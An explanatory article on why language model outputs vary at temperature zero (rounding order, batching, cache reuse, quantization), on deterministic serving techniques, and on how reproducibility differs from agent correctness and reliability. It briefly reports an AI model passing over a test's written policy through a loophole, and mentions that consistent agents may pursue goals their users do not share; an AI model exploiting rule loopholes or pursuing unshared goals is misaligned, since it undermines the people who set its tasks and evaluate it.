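# Reproducibility of large language model outputs and its limits for multi-step agent reliability

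## What does it mean for a model's output to be reproducible?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output is reproducible to the extent that the same input produces the same result. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues point out in *BlockLock* (2026) that if outputs vary between runs, a comparison of two models can give a different result when repeated, and an agent (a model that operates software tools in a loop) can take a different action. "The same result" can mean several things, from identical numbers inside the computation to an identical entry in a customer's account, and a reproducible result can still be wrong.

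### How a model produces text

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its integer index in the model's vocabulary. The model uses this sequence to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token and appends it to the sequence, and the model computes new logits for the next position. Each pick becomes part of the input for all later ones, so if two runs differ in a single token, the text after it can differ too.

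The simplest way to pick is greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, write it as

yₜ = argmax over w of p(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far, and p is the probability that the model gives to a candidate token w. Nothing in this formula is random. With exact arithmetic, the same prompt would always produce the same text.

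The alternative to greedy decoding is sampling, in which the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a lower temperature gives those tokens a larger share of the probability. If a vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 1, the token with the higher logit has a probability of about 73% at temperature 1 and about 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%, which is why practitioners call greedy decoding "temperature zero". Two other settings, top-k and top-p, limit the draw to the most probable tokens.

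Sampling can be repeatable too. A computer generates its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series of draws. If the logits and the seed stay the same, the text does too. But users cannot always control the sampling settings. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with the temperature set to zero, except for reasoning models, which offer no temperature setting and had to be run with the providers' defaults.

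### What a server does with a request

Greedy decoding removes the randomness that developers add deliberately. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this randomness from the variation added by the system running the model, which remains at temperature zero. Understanding where that variation can enter requires a rough knowledge of how a server handles its load.

A server usually groups requests into a batch, which the graphics processor (GPU) computes together. The batch changes as requests arrive and finish. The model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token per step. To avoid recomputing the whole history at every step, the server stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV cache (named for the "keys" and "values" that the model uses when processing later tokens). Servers also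 split long prompts into chunks, reuse the cache when a new request begins with text they have already processed, and discard cached results when memory runs short, then recompute them later.

These choices shouldn't affect the answer, but they can, because they may change the order in which the GPU adds up numbers, and with it the rounding. The resulting shifts in the logits are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the made-up example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slight disturbance swaps their ranking, and the rest of the recipe changes. Qi and colleagues observed a real swap when they ran Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, several times on one prompt, with greedy decoding and no other requests in the batch. At decoding step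 280, a logit that had been 24.625 came out as 24.5, and the model chose a different token. In a separate test with 188 queries that ask a model to call a software function, changing only the shape of the batch altered the generated call in two of them. That is about 1%, which matters more for a program that issues refunds than for a chatbot.

Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab pointed out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that some GPU kernels (programs that carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) are nondeterministic, but all the kernels a language model uses to compute its logits are deterministic. The server's computation as a whole can also be called deterministic, yet its users see nondeterministic results. This is because the server gives the same numbers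 for the same batch of requests, but a user supplies only one request in the batch and doesn't control the others.

### Agents and trajectories

An agent makes many such model calls in a row. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. After a tool call, the agent executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

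One turn of this kind can include hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each of them. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one so that the server can reuse its cache. When the conversation nears the limit of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in), Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. The input to the next model call therefore includes everything the model wrote earlier and everything the tools returned, in full or condensed.

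A run's trajectory is the complete record of its instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results, in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent's final message may state that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

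### Four levels of agreement

Suppose a shop runs a support agent that can list and cancel a customer's orders. A customer has bought the same lamp twice, as order 1041 and, a minute later, order 1042. She asks the agent to cancel the duplicate, meaning 1042. An engineer runs the agent twice on this request and compares the runs. The two runs can agree at four levels, from strictest to loosest.

| Level | What the two runs share | What can still differ |
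|---|---|---|
| Identical logits | Every score for every possible next token, bit for bit | The token drawn, if the program samples with different seeds |
| Identical text | Every generated token | The scores: the winning token leads by a wide margin, and a small shift leaves it in front |
| Same meaning or action | A call that cancels order 1042 | The wording: one run writes "the second lamp", the other "the later order" |
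| Same task outcome | A database with 1041 active and 1042 cancelled | The route: one run cancels at once, the other checks the delivery status first |

Outputs that agree at a looser level in the table can still differ at a stricter one, and such differences occur in practice. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) bases its serving method on the observation that the next token will probably stay the same even when the batch changes, so matching text is much easier to get than matching logits. Joshi and colleagues report from earlier studies that final answers are often far more stable than the raw text around them. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents pick similar types of action from run to run but vary the order in which they take them.

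Inferring looser reproducibility from stricter reproducibility is safer than the reverse, but it still depends on certain conditions. Identical logits produce identical text only if the program also picks tokens in the same way, either greedily or with the same seed. Identical text produces the same tool call, but the effect of the call depends on the world outside the model. If the warehouse ships order 1042 between two runs, the same cancellation request succeeds in the first run and fails in the second.

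Now suppose that the order list shows the newest purchase first, and that the model treats the second order in the list as the duplicate. It cancels order 1041, which the customer wanted to keep. The engineer resets the database and runs the agent again under the same conditions. The logits, text, call and final state of the database all match bit for bit, so the result is reproducible at all four levels even though the agent cancelled the wrong order. A hundred more runs would give the same result, and a test that only compares runs with one another would pass every time.

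Joshi and colleagues add a property they call distributional reproducibility. If the agent samples its outputs and cancels the right order in about 90 of 100 runs, it should do so in about 90 of the next 100. They consider this a better default goal than identical bits, because one fixed answer per prompt hides how often the model would have answered differently. Distributional reproducibility is a different claim from bitwise agreement, and testing it requires comparing two large sets of runs rather than a single pair.

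### A formal definition

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the strictest level. The definition first fixes a configuration, consisting of the model's weights, its number formats, and every aspect of the hardware and software that can affect a computed value. Each time the server emits a token for a request, it records the logits and the chosen token. A request's view is the ordered sequence of its records. The view leaves out the other requests in the batch, the request's position among them, and any steps the request spent waiting.

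On this definition, an inference system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (in practice, the same seed and settings) produce identical logits, to the last bit, and identical tokens at every output position that both runs reach. This must hold for any two executions under the same configuration. If one run stops early, its logits and tokens must exactly match the beginning of the longer run's.

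The definition does not mention batches, chunks or caches, so a server may manage them in any way that does not affect the output. It also allows sampling, since the seed is one of the things that must match. The definition covers only the model server. If a tool returns something different on an agent's second run, the next prompt will differ too, and the definition does not require the later outputs to match.

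Reproducibility also does not guarantee that the output is good. Qin and colleagues state that their definition is "not a functional-correctness specification" and give the example of an engine that returns zero for every logit and always emits token number zero. This engine is deterministic but does not implement the model. The lamp agent's output can likewise be reproducible and wrong, even though its server computes exactly what the model prescribes, because the model has misread the request.

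### Reproducible, correct, reliable

Reproducibility describes how closely the results of different runs match, whether or not those results are correct. To judge whether a result is correct, someone has to set a standard for the task, and that standard can be flawed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. A reliable agent gets the right result across different situations, including when a customer words the request differently or a tool returns an error.

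The literature does not use these terms uniformly. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (limited damage when something goes wrong). They deliberately exclude accuracy. Their score for consistency of outcome is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent scores 0 on a task if it succeeds in half its runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in 80%, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Because the score measures only variation, it has to be used with a measure of success, such as pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

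Mehta (2026) measured consistent failure of this kind in *Confident and Wrong*, running four models five times each on 50 real bugs in open-source Python projects. GPT-5, since superseded, submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs, and 44% of those patches passed the projects' tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five patches failed. Mehta calls this a silent semantic failure, because monitoring that only checks whether the agent finished its job doesn't detect it. The runs used sampling at temperature 0.5, so the text could vary, and the wrong patches for a bug overlapped only partly in wording, scoring 0.27 against 0.01 for patches to unrelated bugs. On a measure of similar meaning, they scored 0.85 against 0.53. Mehta concludes that the model misreads the bug the same way each time. The comparison with unrelated bugs probably overstates the evidence for that conclusion somewhat, since any two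 attempts at one bug tend to touch the same code, but it doesn't affect the finding that all five attempts failed on 19 bugs.

How well consistency indicates correctness seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 agent runs with repeated inputs. Consistent agents were right more often overall, but the pattern reversed on the hardest questions. Of 61 cases in which a model followed at most two distinct sequences of actions, the scoring marked 52 wrong, although the paper's own check of such cases attributes only about 70% to an agent that had actually settled on a wrong answer. Failed runs can also differ from one another. On simulated customer-service tasks, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.95 between pairs of successful runs and 0.40 between pairs of failed runs, which suggests that agents often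 repeat part of a failing plan and improvise the rest.

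## Why does the same prompt give different outputs at temperature zero?

With greedy decoding, two runs on the same prompt can produce different text only if their logits differ at some point. Rounding errors depend on the order in which the GPU adds numbers, so the logits can differ slightly between runs. This difference can change the text when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

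Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a format that keeps three significant digits. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,253.4, but the format rounds this to 1,250, so part of the smaller number is lost.

Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. BF16 can represent every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even ones. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for such cases selects the number whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore gives two different answers:

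(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the first line, rounding removes each 1 as it is added. In the second, the two 1s are added together first, and their sum is large enough not to be lost to rounding. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the numbers differently can change the sum. With more numbers, there are more possible results. Thinking Machines summed eight numbers that add up to exactly zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, even though the test used a format with about 16 decimal digits of precision.

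Unlike the BF16 example, real kernels usually keep the running total in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits and round to BF16 only at the end. In that format, both orders in the example give 258. But 32-bit additions also round, so the order can still change the total slightly, and the final rounding to BF16 can magnify the difference. Suppose one order gives a total of 257 and another gives 257.00003, the next number that the 32-bit format can represent. Rounded to BF16, the first total becomes 256 and the second becomes 258. The model's next layer, one of dozens, then receives a different input.

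### Why kernels change the order

Most of a model's computation consists of matrix multiplications. Every number in the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them, and the kernel must divide this work among the GPU's cores. The simplest method, tiling, cuts the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes all its sums from start to finish. Thinking Machines gives the example of a result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Tiles of 128 by 128 would divide it into 64 pieces. The H100 GPUs that Gond and colleagues used have 114 cores, so 50 would be idle.

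A kernel can also split each sum across several cores to keep more of them busy. In this method, called split-K after the letter programmers use for the length of each sum, each core adds up part of the products and a final step combines the partial totals. Suppose a kernel has to add 256, 1, 1 and 1, rounding to BF16 after each addition. BF16 cannot represent the exact answer, 259. A single core working from left to right gets 256. If one core adds 256 and 1 while another adds 1 and 1, the partial totals are 256 and 2, and the result is 258.

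Whether splitting is faster depends on the batch size. During decoding, each request contributes one row to the matrix, so a large batch provides plenty of tiles, but a small one may not. Small batches are also better suited to different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order. For a single request, the fastest kernels often don't use the GPU's specialized matrix units at all. Attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, has the same problem. Its kernels often split a long context among several cores, and the number of parts can depend on how many requests are available to keep the cores busy.

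Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect with a short program that multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the two results for that row should have been identical, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, so individual products could reach a million, and a gap this large is not typical of a language model.

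The number of other requests in a batch can change an output, but their content generally doesn't. Gond and colleagues observe that most kernels add numbers in the same order for every row in a batch of a given size, so a row's result doesn't depend on its position or on what its neighbors contain. They note an exception in one common method of combining results from several GPUs, where the order varies with a token's position in the batch.

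### Random timing or a changing batch?

An older and still common explanation is that concurrency causes the variation. Suppose 100 cores each add one number to a shared total using an operation called an atomic add. The hardware guarantees that every number is added but not in which order, which depends on which core finishes first. Running the same program twice on the same data can therefore give different sums.

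Horace He and Thinking Machines rejected this explanation for language models. They argued that the kernels in the forward pass, which turns a sequence of tokens into logits, are deterministic because they typically use no atomic adds. A batch usually has enough independent sums to keep the cores busy without splitting any of them, and when a kernel does split a sum, it can combine the partial totals in a fixed order. When they multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bitwise identical, even though the GPU was using floating-point numbers and many cores at once.

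On their account, outputs vary with the load on the server, because the number of other users determines the batch size, which determines the order of addition. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise calls the concurrency explanation incomplete. If the batch-size explanation is right, moving to a different kind of processor won't help, since servers that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs group requests too.

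Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. (It used the much smaller Qwen3-8B for a speed test, and some secondary accounts confuse the two.) The 1,000 completions included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The eight can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72.

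When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because if sampling or random timing elsewhere in the server had caused much of the variation, some of it should have remained after the switch.

A larger batch doesn't necessarily cause a larger deviation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and then in four different batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the solo run at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts, and in a mixed batch of 128, it matched the solo run throughout. One prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the pattern fits a kernel that switches between a few methods. With such a kernel, two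 batch sizes give the same output if they lead to the same method, or if the rounding differences don't change any token.

### When two tokens are nearly tied

A change in the logits alters the text only if it changes which token comes first. Let z₁ be the logit of the leading token, z₂ that of the runner-up, and Δ = z₁ − z₂ the margin between them. If a different order of addition shifts the two logits by e₁ and e₂, the runner-up overtakes the leader when

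e₂ − e₁ > Δ.

If no logit shifts by more than ε, the top token can change only when its logit exceeds the second-highest by 2ε or less, because in the worst case the top logit falls by ε while the second-highest rises by ε.

BF16 makes small margins more likely because its steps are coarse. Between 16 and 32, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. In the swap described earlier, a logit of 24.625 came out as 24.5, a difference of exactly one step. Two tokens with slightly different scores can also round to the same number, so the program needs a rule to choose between them. The serving software SGLang, for example, takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

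Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format that has three more significant binary digits but covers a narrower range. They ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 math problems in both formats. The outputs diverged on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16. On comparable prompts where the formats agreed, the median margin between the two leading tokens was about 5.9. The margin predicted which outputs would diverge, but the size of the rounding error didn't, because errors had accumulated in the model's layers in both groups. These results don't contradict a claim of determinism under a fixed configuration, because changing the number format changes the configuration. Repeated runs within each format were identical.

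Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured changes caused by batching alone. They tested five models on three sets of math and coding problems and compared each batched run with a reference run that kept the order of addition fixed. They counted only the steps up to the first difference, because after that the model is continuing two different texts. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of those steps produced a different token. On four of the models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates, and usually among the top two. On the fifth, a smaller model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about a tenth of the replacements came from outside the top 50. Near-ties therefore explain most of the changes, but perhaps not all.

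It is less clear whether small errors build up over an answer until they change a token. Gond and colleagues describe numerical drift as spreading from one decoding step to the next. Chu and colleagues looked for such drift in the KV cache and found no growth before the first different token. The cached values differed slightly from the reference throughout, and the gap jumped by a factor of at least 12 when that token appeared. When they corrected the cache only at the steps where a token had changed, the outputs of four models matched the reference completely, with each model needing an average of between about one and 2.4 corrections per answer. This suggests that each step carries a small risk of changing the token, and that the risk at each step doesn't increase as the answer gets longer.

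Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and saved the outputs as a reference. They then sent the same requests at six per second, so that the server grouped them into changing batches. Every output was 512 tokens long. Most answers matched the reference for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. This is roughly consistent with the results of Chu and colleagues, who found that this model changed its token on 0.48% of steps in one set of math problems. If every step carried that risk independently, the first change would come after about 200 tokens on average, and one answer in twelve would reach 512 tokens without any.

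Gond and colleagues counted how many tokens matched between the first difference and the second, and for most requests the number was close to zero. This is partly because they compared the texts position by position. If one run inserts an extra word, the rest of the sentence no longer lines up, even if it's otherwise the same. More importantly, the two runs have different inputs after the first difference, since one continues from "Queens, New York" and the other from "New York City". Later differences can therefore arise without rounding.

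Outputs can differ in text and still give the same result. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on programming problems in BF16 and FP16, only 26.2% of the outputs matched token for token, but in 97.6% of cases the two programs either both passed their tests or both failed. On 19% of math problems, however, the same model's final answer was right in one format and wrong in the other. An early change has more chances to affect the result in a long chain of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the batch size and the number and type of GPUs.

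### Stable, chaotic and signal-dominated regimes

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined how a tiny numerical change travels through a model. They took the list of numbers that represents a prompt at the model's input, written x, and moved it a distance ε in some direction v. Then they measured how far this moved f(x), the internal state from which the model computes its logits, in proportion to the size of the change:

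D = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε.

With exact arithmetic, D would normally approach a fixed value as ε shrinks. In a real model, its behavior depends on the size of ε, and Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

The smallest changes fall in the stable regime, where rounding erases them and the output is identical to the last bit. For Llama-3.1-8B in 32-bit arithmetic, this held on one prompt for changes up to about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ on average, with some variation between directions. In the chaotic regime, slightly larger changes survive the first rounding, and the model's layers can then amplify them enormously. Rounding errors dominate, so the effect on the output has little to do with the direction of the original change. A large enough change, such as 0.1, outweighs the rounding errors. In this signal-dominated regime, the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others, broadly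 as calculus predicts.

When Islam and colleagues increased ε in very small steps through the transition out of the stable regime, most steps had no effect on the output, but a few caused a sudden jump. Switching to BF16 or to 64-bit arithmetic moved the boundaries between the regimes but didn't remove them. More precise arithmetic can therefore make accidental differences smaller and rarer, but it doesn't guarantee identical results.

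Islam and colleagues also tested how such changes affect the choice of token, using near-ties they had constructed. They started with the prompt "The capital of France is", for which one token normally has a clear lead, and adjusted its numerical representation until the top two tokens were almost level. They then applied a grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸ in either of two directions. Neighboring points on the grid gave different top tokens about 16% of the time, in a pattern that resembled random noise. In their tests on ordinary prompts, the average margin was at least 0.5, so the experiment shows only how erratic the choice becomes once there is a near-tie. The 0.3% to 1.3% measured by Chu and colleagues is a better guide to how often near-ties occur in practice.

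Islam and colleagues changed the model's input, whereas a different batch size on a busy server changes the rounding inside every layer, so their thresholds don't carry over directly. They also attribute failure rates of 23% and 31%, reported for two systems of cooperating agents, to numerical instability. They didn't run any agents, and their experiments don't test that claim.

### Cache reuse and quantization

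A server can process a request in different ways even when it is handling no others. For example, it may use speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them in a single pass. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this method matched ordinary decoding on 95% of outputs once the researchers had fixed bookkeeping errors in the software. They attributed the remaining differences to floating-point rounding.

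A more common case is the reuse of cached results from earlier requests. Thinking Machines shows that this reuse can change how a sum is grouped, although in principle reading a stored result should be the same as computing it again. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. If it processes 128 tokens at once, it needs four blocks. If 80 of them are already cached, it needs five, three for the cached tokens and two for the 48 new ones, so the order of addition changes even though the text is the same.

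*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures how often cache reuse changes the output. The study used greedy decoding and sent requests one at a time, which ruled out any effect of batching. Its main workload was 80 tool-use tasks, each with about ten requests that resend the growing conversation. With cache reuse switched off, repeated runs were identical in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving software, down to the probability of every token. With reuse switched on, Qwen2.5-7B in a 16-bit format diverged from the uncached run on 37.4% of the tasks, averaged over ten random task orders. On math problems that each took a single request, reuse changed only 3.5% of the 16-bit outputs.

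These differences were also deterministic. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs also repeated exactly. They still differed from the uncached runs because the two added numbers in different orders. As with batch size, the server is deterministic, but its output depends on something the user doesn't supply. The cache's contents depend on earlier requests, and servers don't normally clear it between runs. The serving program llama.cpp also has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. Under one fixed task order, rerunning the workload changed 31 of the 80 tasks with this cache active and only 1 with it disabled.

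Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, made the effect of cache reuse much larger. For the same model on llama.cpp, the share of tasks that diverged from the uncached run rose from 37.4% at 16 bits to 59.5% at 8 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. At 3 bits it was 77.1%. (In an earlier round with a single task order and the second cache active, the 16-bit and 4-bit figures were 36.2% and 75.0%.)

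Quantization appears to do this by increasing how much the margin changes between cached and recomputed results, rather than by making the model less certain and leaving more tokens nearly tied. The typical change was 0.028 at 16 bits and 0.16 at 4 bits, while the share of tokens with a margin below 0.1 stayed at about 0.5% to 0.6% in all four formats. A larger change can overturn a larger lead, as the counts for the 4-bit model show.

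| Margin between the top two tokens | Token positions | Positions where the token changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

The top rows contain too few positions for precise rates, but the decline is clear. Most of the changes occurred at margins above 0.1 because more positions have margins in that range.

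To test whether the rounded weights or the arithmetic caused more of the divergence, the experimenters converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format. This left their values almost unchanged but allowed llama.cpp to use its ordinary 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell from 81.9% of tasks to 33.4% under the same task orders, so the arithmetic was mainly responsible. With quantized weights, llama.cpp uses one kernel for up to eight tokens at a time and another for more than eight, and both first round the intermediate values to 8 bits. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of rounding these values and switching kernels. It also doesn't establish that quantization has the same effect elsewhere, because the other serving program in the study, vLLM, ran only 16-bit models.

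The tool-use tasks were too hard for these small models to show whether cache reuse makes answers worse. On the math problems, which the models solved about 90% of the time, *Same Request, Different Answer* compared 1,300 pairs of cached and uncached answers. In 20 pairs, only one answer was right. It was the cached answer in 13 pairs and the uncached answer in seven, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

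## How is a model server made bitwise deterministic, and what does it cost?

Processing each request alone would avoid most of the variation between runs, because no other request could change the order of addition, but it would leave most of the GPU idle. Engineers have therefore tried to keep batching and still control the arithmetic by rewriting the kernels, checking the output after generating it, or restricting the shapes in which ordinary kernels run.

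Processing requests one at a time isn't always enough, either. Qi and colleagues observed the swapped token in Qwen3-8B with no other requests in the batch. They traced it to the attention kernel that Nvidia's cuDNN library supplies by default on an H100 GPU. Once they disabled that kernel, repeated runs were bitwise identical. Thinking Machines Lab's claim that every kernel in the forward pass is deterministic therefore has at least one exception, and a server has to exclude nondeterministic kernels before any other method can work.

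### Batch-invariant kernels

Ordinary kernels split sums when a batch is too small to keep all the cores busy, but a batch-invariant kernel has to use the same method for every batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the resulting inefficiency with a kernel that sums rows of numbers on two cores. Always splitting each row between the cores adds unnecessary work when there are four rows, while never splitting leaves one core idle when there is only one row.

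Three kinds of operation in a language model need this treatment. The simplest is normalization, which rescales the numbers representing each token. The common version, RMSNorm, divides each of a token's numbers by the square root of the average of their squares. Computing that average requires a sum, which the kernel must always split in the same way. One solution is to give each token to one core, whatever the batch size. Gond and colleagues found that the batch-invariant version from Thinking Machines took up to 50% longer than SGLang's standard kernel.

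In matrix multiplication, the kernel must fix the size of its tiles, the hardware instruction it uses, and whether it splits the sums. These choices can depend on the dimensions of the weight matrix, which stay the same while the server runs, but not on the number of input rows, which changes with the batch. The kernel that Thinking Machines published never splits a sum. On one matrix multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gond and colleagues measured a peak of 194 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) for this kernel and 527 for Nvidia's standard one, a drop of 63%. Some of that gap comes from unfinished engineering, because the batch-invariant kernel also lacked newer hardware features unrelated to the order of addition.

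Attention is the hardest of the three to make deterministic. The model's design fixes the length of each sum in a matrix multiplication, but the sums in attention run over all the earlier tokens, so they grow with the text. The grouping within a sum can also depend on how those tokens reach the kernel, as it does when a server reuses cached results. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that processes 100 tokens in prefill and then generates 50 in decode. An ordinary kernel groups these 150 tokens differently than if it had processed them all in prefill. A kernel can therefore be batch-invariant and still give different results for the same text.

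A batch-invariant attention kernel can either avoid splitting the context across cores, which slows down small batches of long requests, or split it by fixing the size of each part rather than the number of parts. With parts of 256 tokens, a context of 1,000 tokens always divides into three full parts and one of 232, however many cores are free.

Attention is the hardest operation to design a batch-invariant kernel for, but matrix multiplication can add more time. Zhao and colleagues measured one decode step of Qwen3-235B-A22B with standard and batch-invariant kernels. The batch-invariant kernels added 8.6 to 19.2 milliseconds to each of the four groups of matrix multiplications, 14 milliseconds to attention, and 0.2 milliseconds to normalization.

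The server also has to control what happens outside these kernels. If the model runs on several GPUs, the server must combine their partial results in a fixed order. If it samples, each random draw must depend only on the request's seed and the token's position in the text. SGLang does this by computing the noise for each draw from a hash of the seed.

The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, combine these measures. According to Xin and colleagues, both modes keep one conservative kernel for each operation, with unsplit attention and a fixed order for combining results across GPUs. They need this restriction because an ordinary server also chooses between kernels according to the batch, and two kernels may round the same sum differently even if each is batch-invariant. In one attention setting, changing the tile width changed 31 of 32 token probabilities,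 but on Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 configurations of another kernel all agreed exactly. Nothing in the source code indicated whether changing a kernel's configuration would change its results.

Xin and colleagues built Detent to recover some of the lost speed. It analyzes the program that selects kernels, finds the few values through which the batch can influence the selection, and replaces them with constants suited to the expected traffic. For attention on Llama-3.1-70B, three constants were enough. On two models running on four H100s, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the ordinary servers, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Detent still relies on users to supply batch-invariant kernels.

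Each new kernel therefore needs its own check, and AI agents now write many of them. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 published agent-written kernels that process batches of independent inputs, and confirmed that 19 broke batch invariance. One attention kernel, for example, calculated the number of parts from the batch size. The usual correctness tests can miss this because they accept any result close enough to a reference. When Bao and colleagues added a batch-invariance test to the agents' development loop, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept about 92% of their average speedup.

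### Generating first and checking afterwards

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, lets the server generate text with its ordinary kernels and then checks the text by recomputing a fixed number of tokens at a time. Most kernels add numbers in the same order when the input size is the same, so the recomputed result doesn't depend on the server's traffic.

Suppose the check covers four tokens. The server first processes the prompt without mixing it with other requests, which makes the first token, "The", reproducible. It then generates "order", "was" and "shipped" in ordinary batches. To check them, it feeds "The order was shipped" back into the model in a single pass, which predicts the token that should follow each of the four. If the predictions are "order", "was", "sent" and a fourth token, the first two match, so the server releases them. It also releases "sent", because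 the model computed it from text that had already passed the check. It discards "shipped" and the fourth prediction, which was based on it, and continues from "The order was sent". If all the tokens had matched, the server would have kept the fourth prediction as an extra token. Every check therefore produces at least one new token, so the server can't get stuck.

Even when the tokens match, the ordinary kernels have written slightly different numbers into the KV cache, which could change a later token. The server therefore overwrites these numbers with the values from the check. At the end of an answer, the server fills any unused places with dummy tokens to keep the shape the same.

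Checking more tokens at once uses the GPU more efficiently, but a mismatch then forces the server to discard more text. Small checks take up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.05 milliseconds for checks of 512 tokens. Recomputation added about 7% to the work with 32 tokens per check and 46% with 256. Gond and colleagues check short stretches from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests, which gives most of the speed of large checks and avoids most of their extra recomputation.

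LLM-42 suits a server on which only some users need determinism. In one test, ordinary SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to about 415 tokens per second, which Gond and colleagues report as a 56% loss. LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second in the same situation because it checked only the request that needed determinism.

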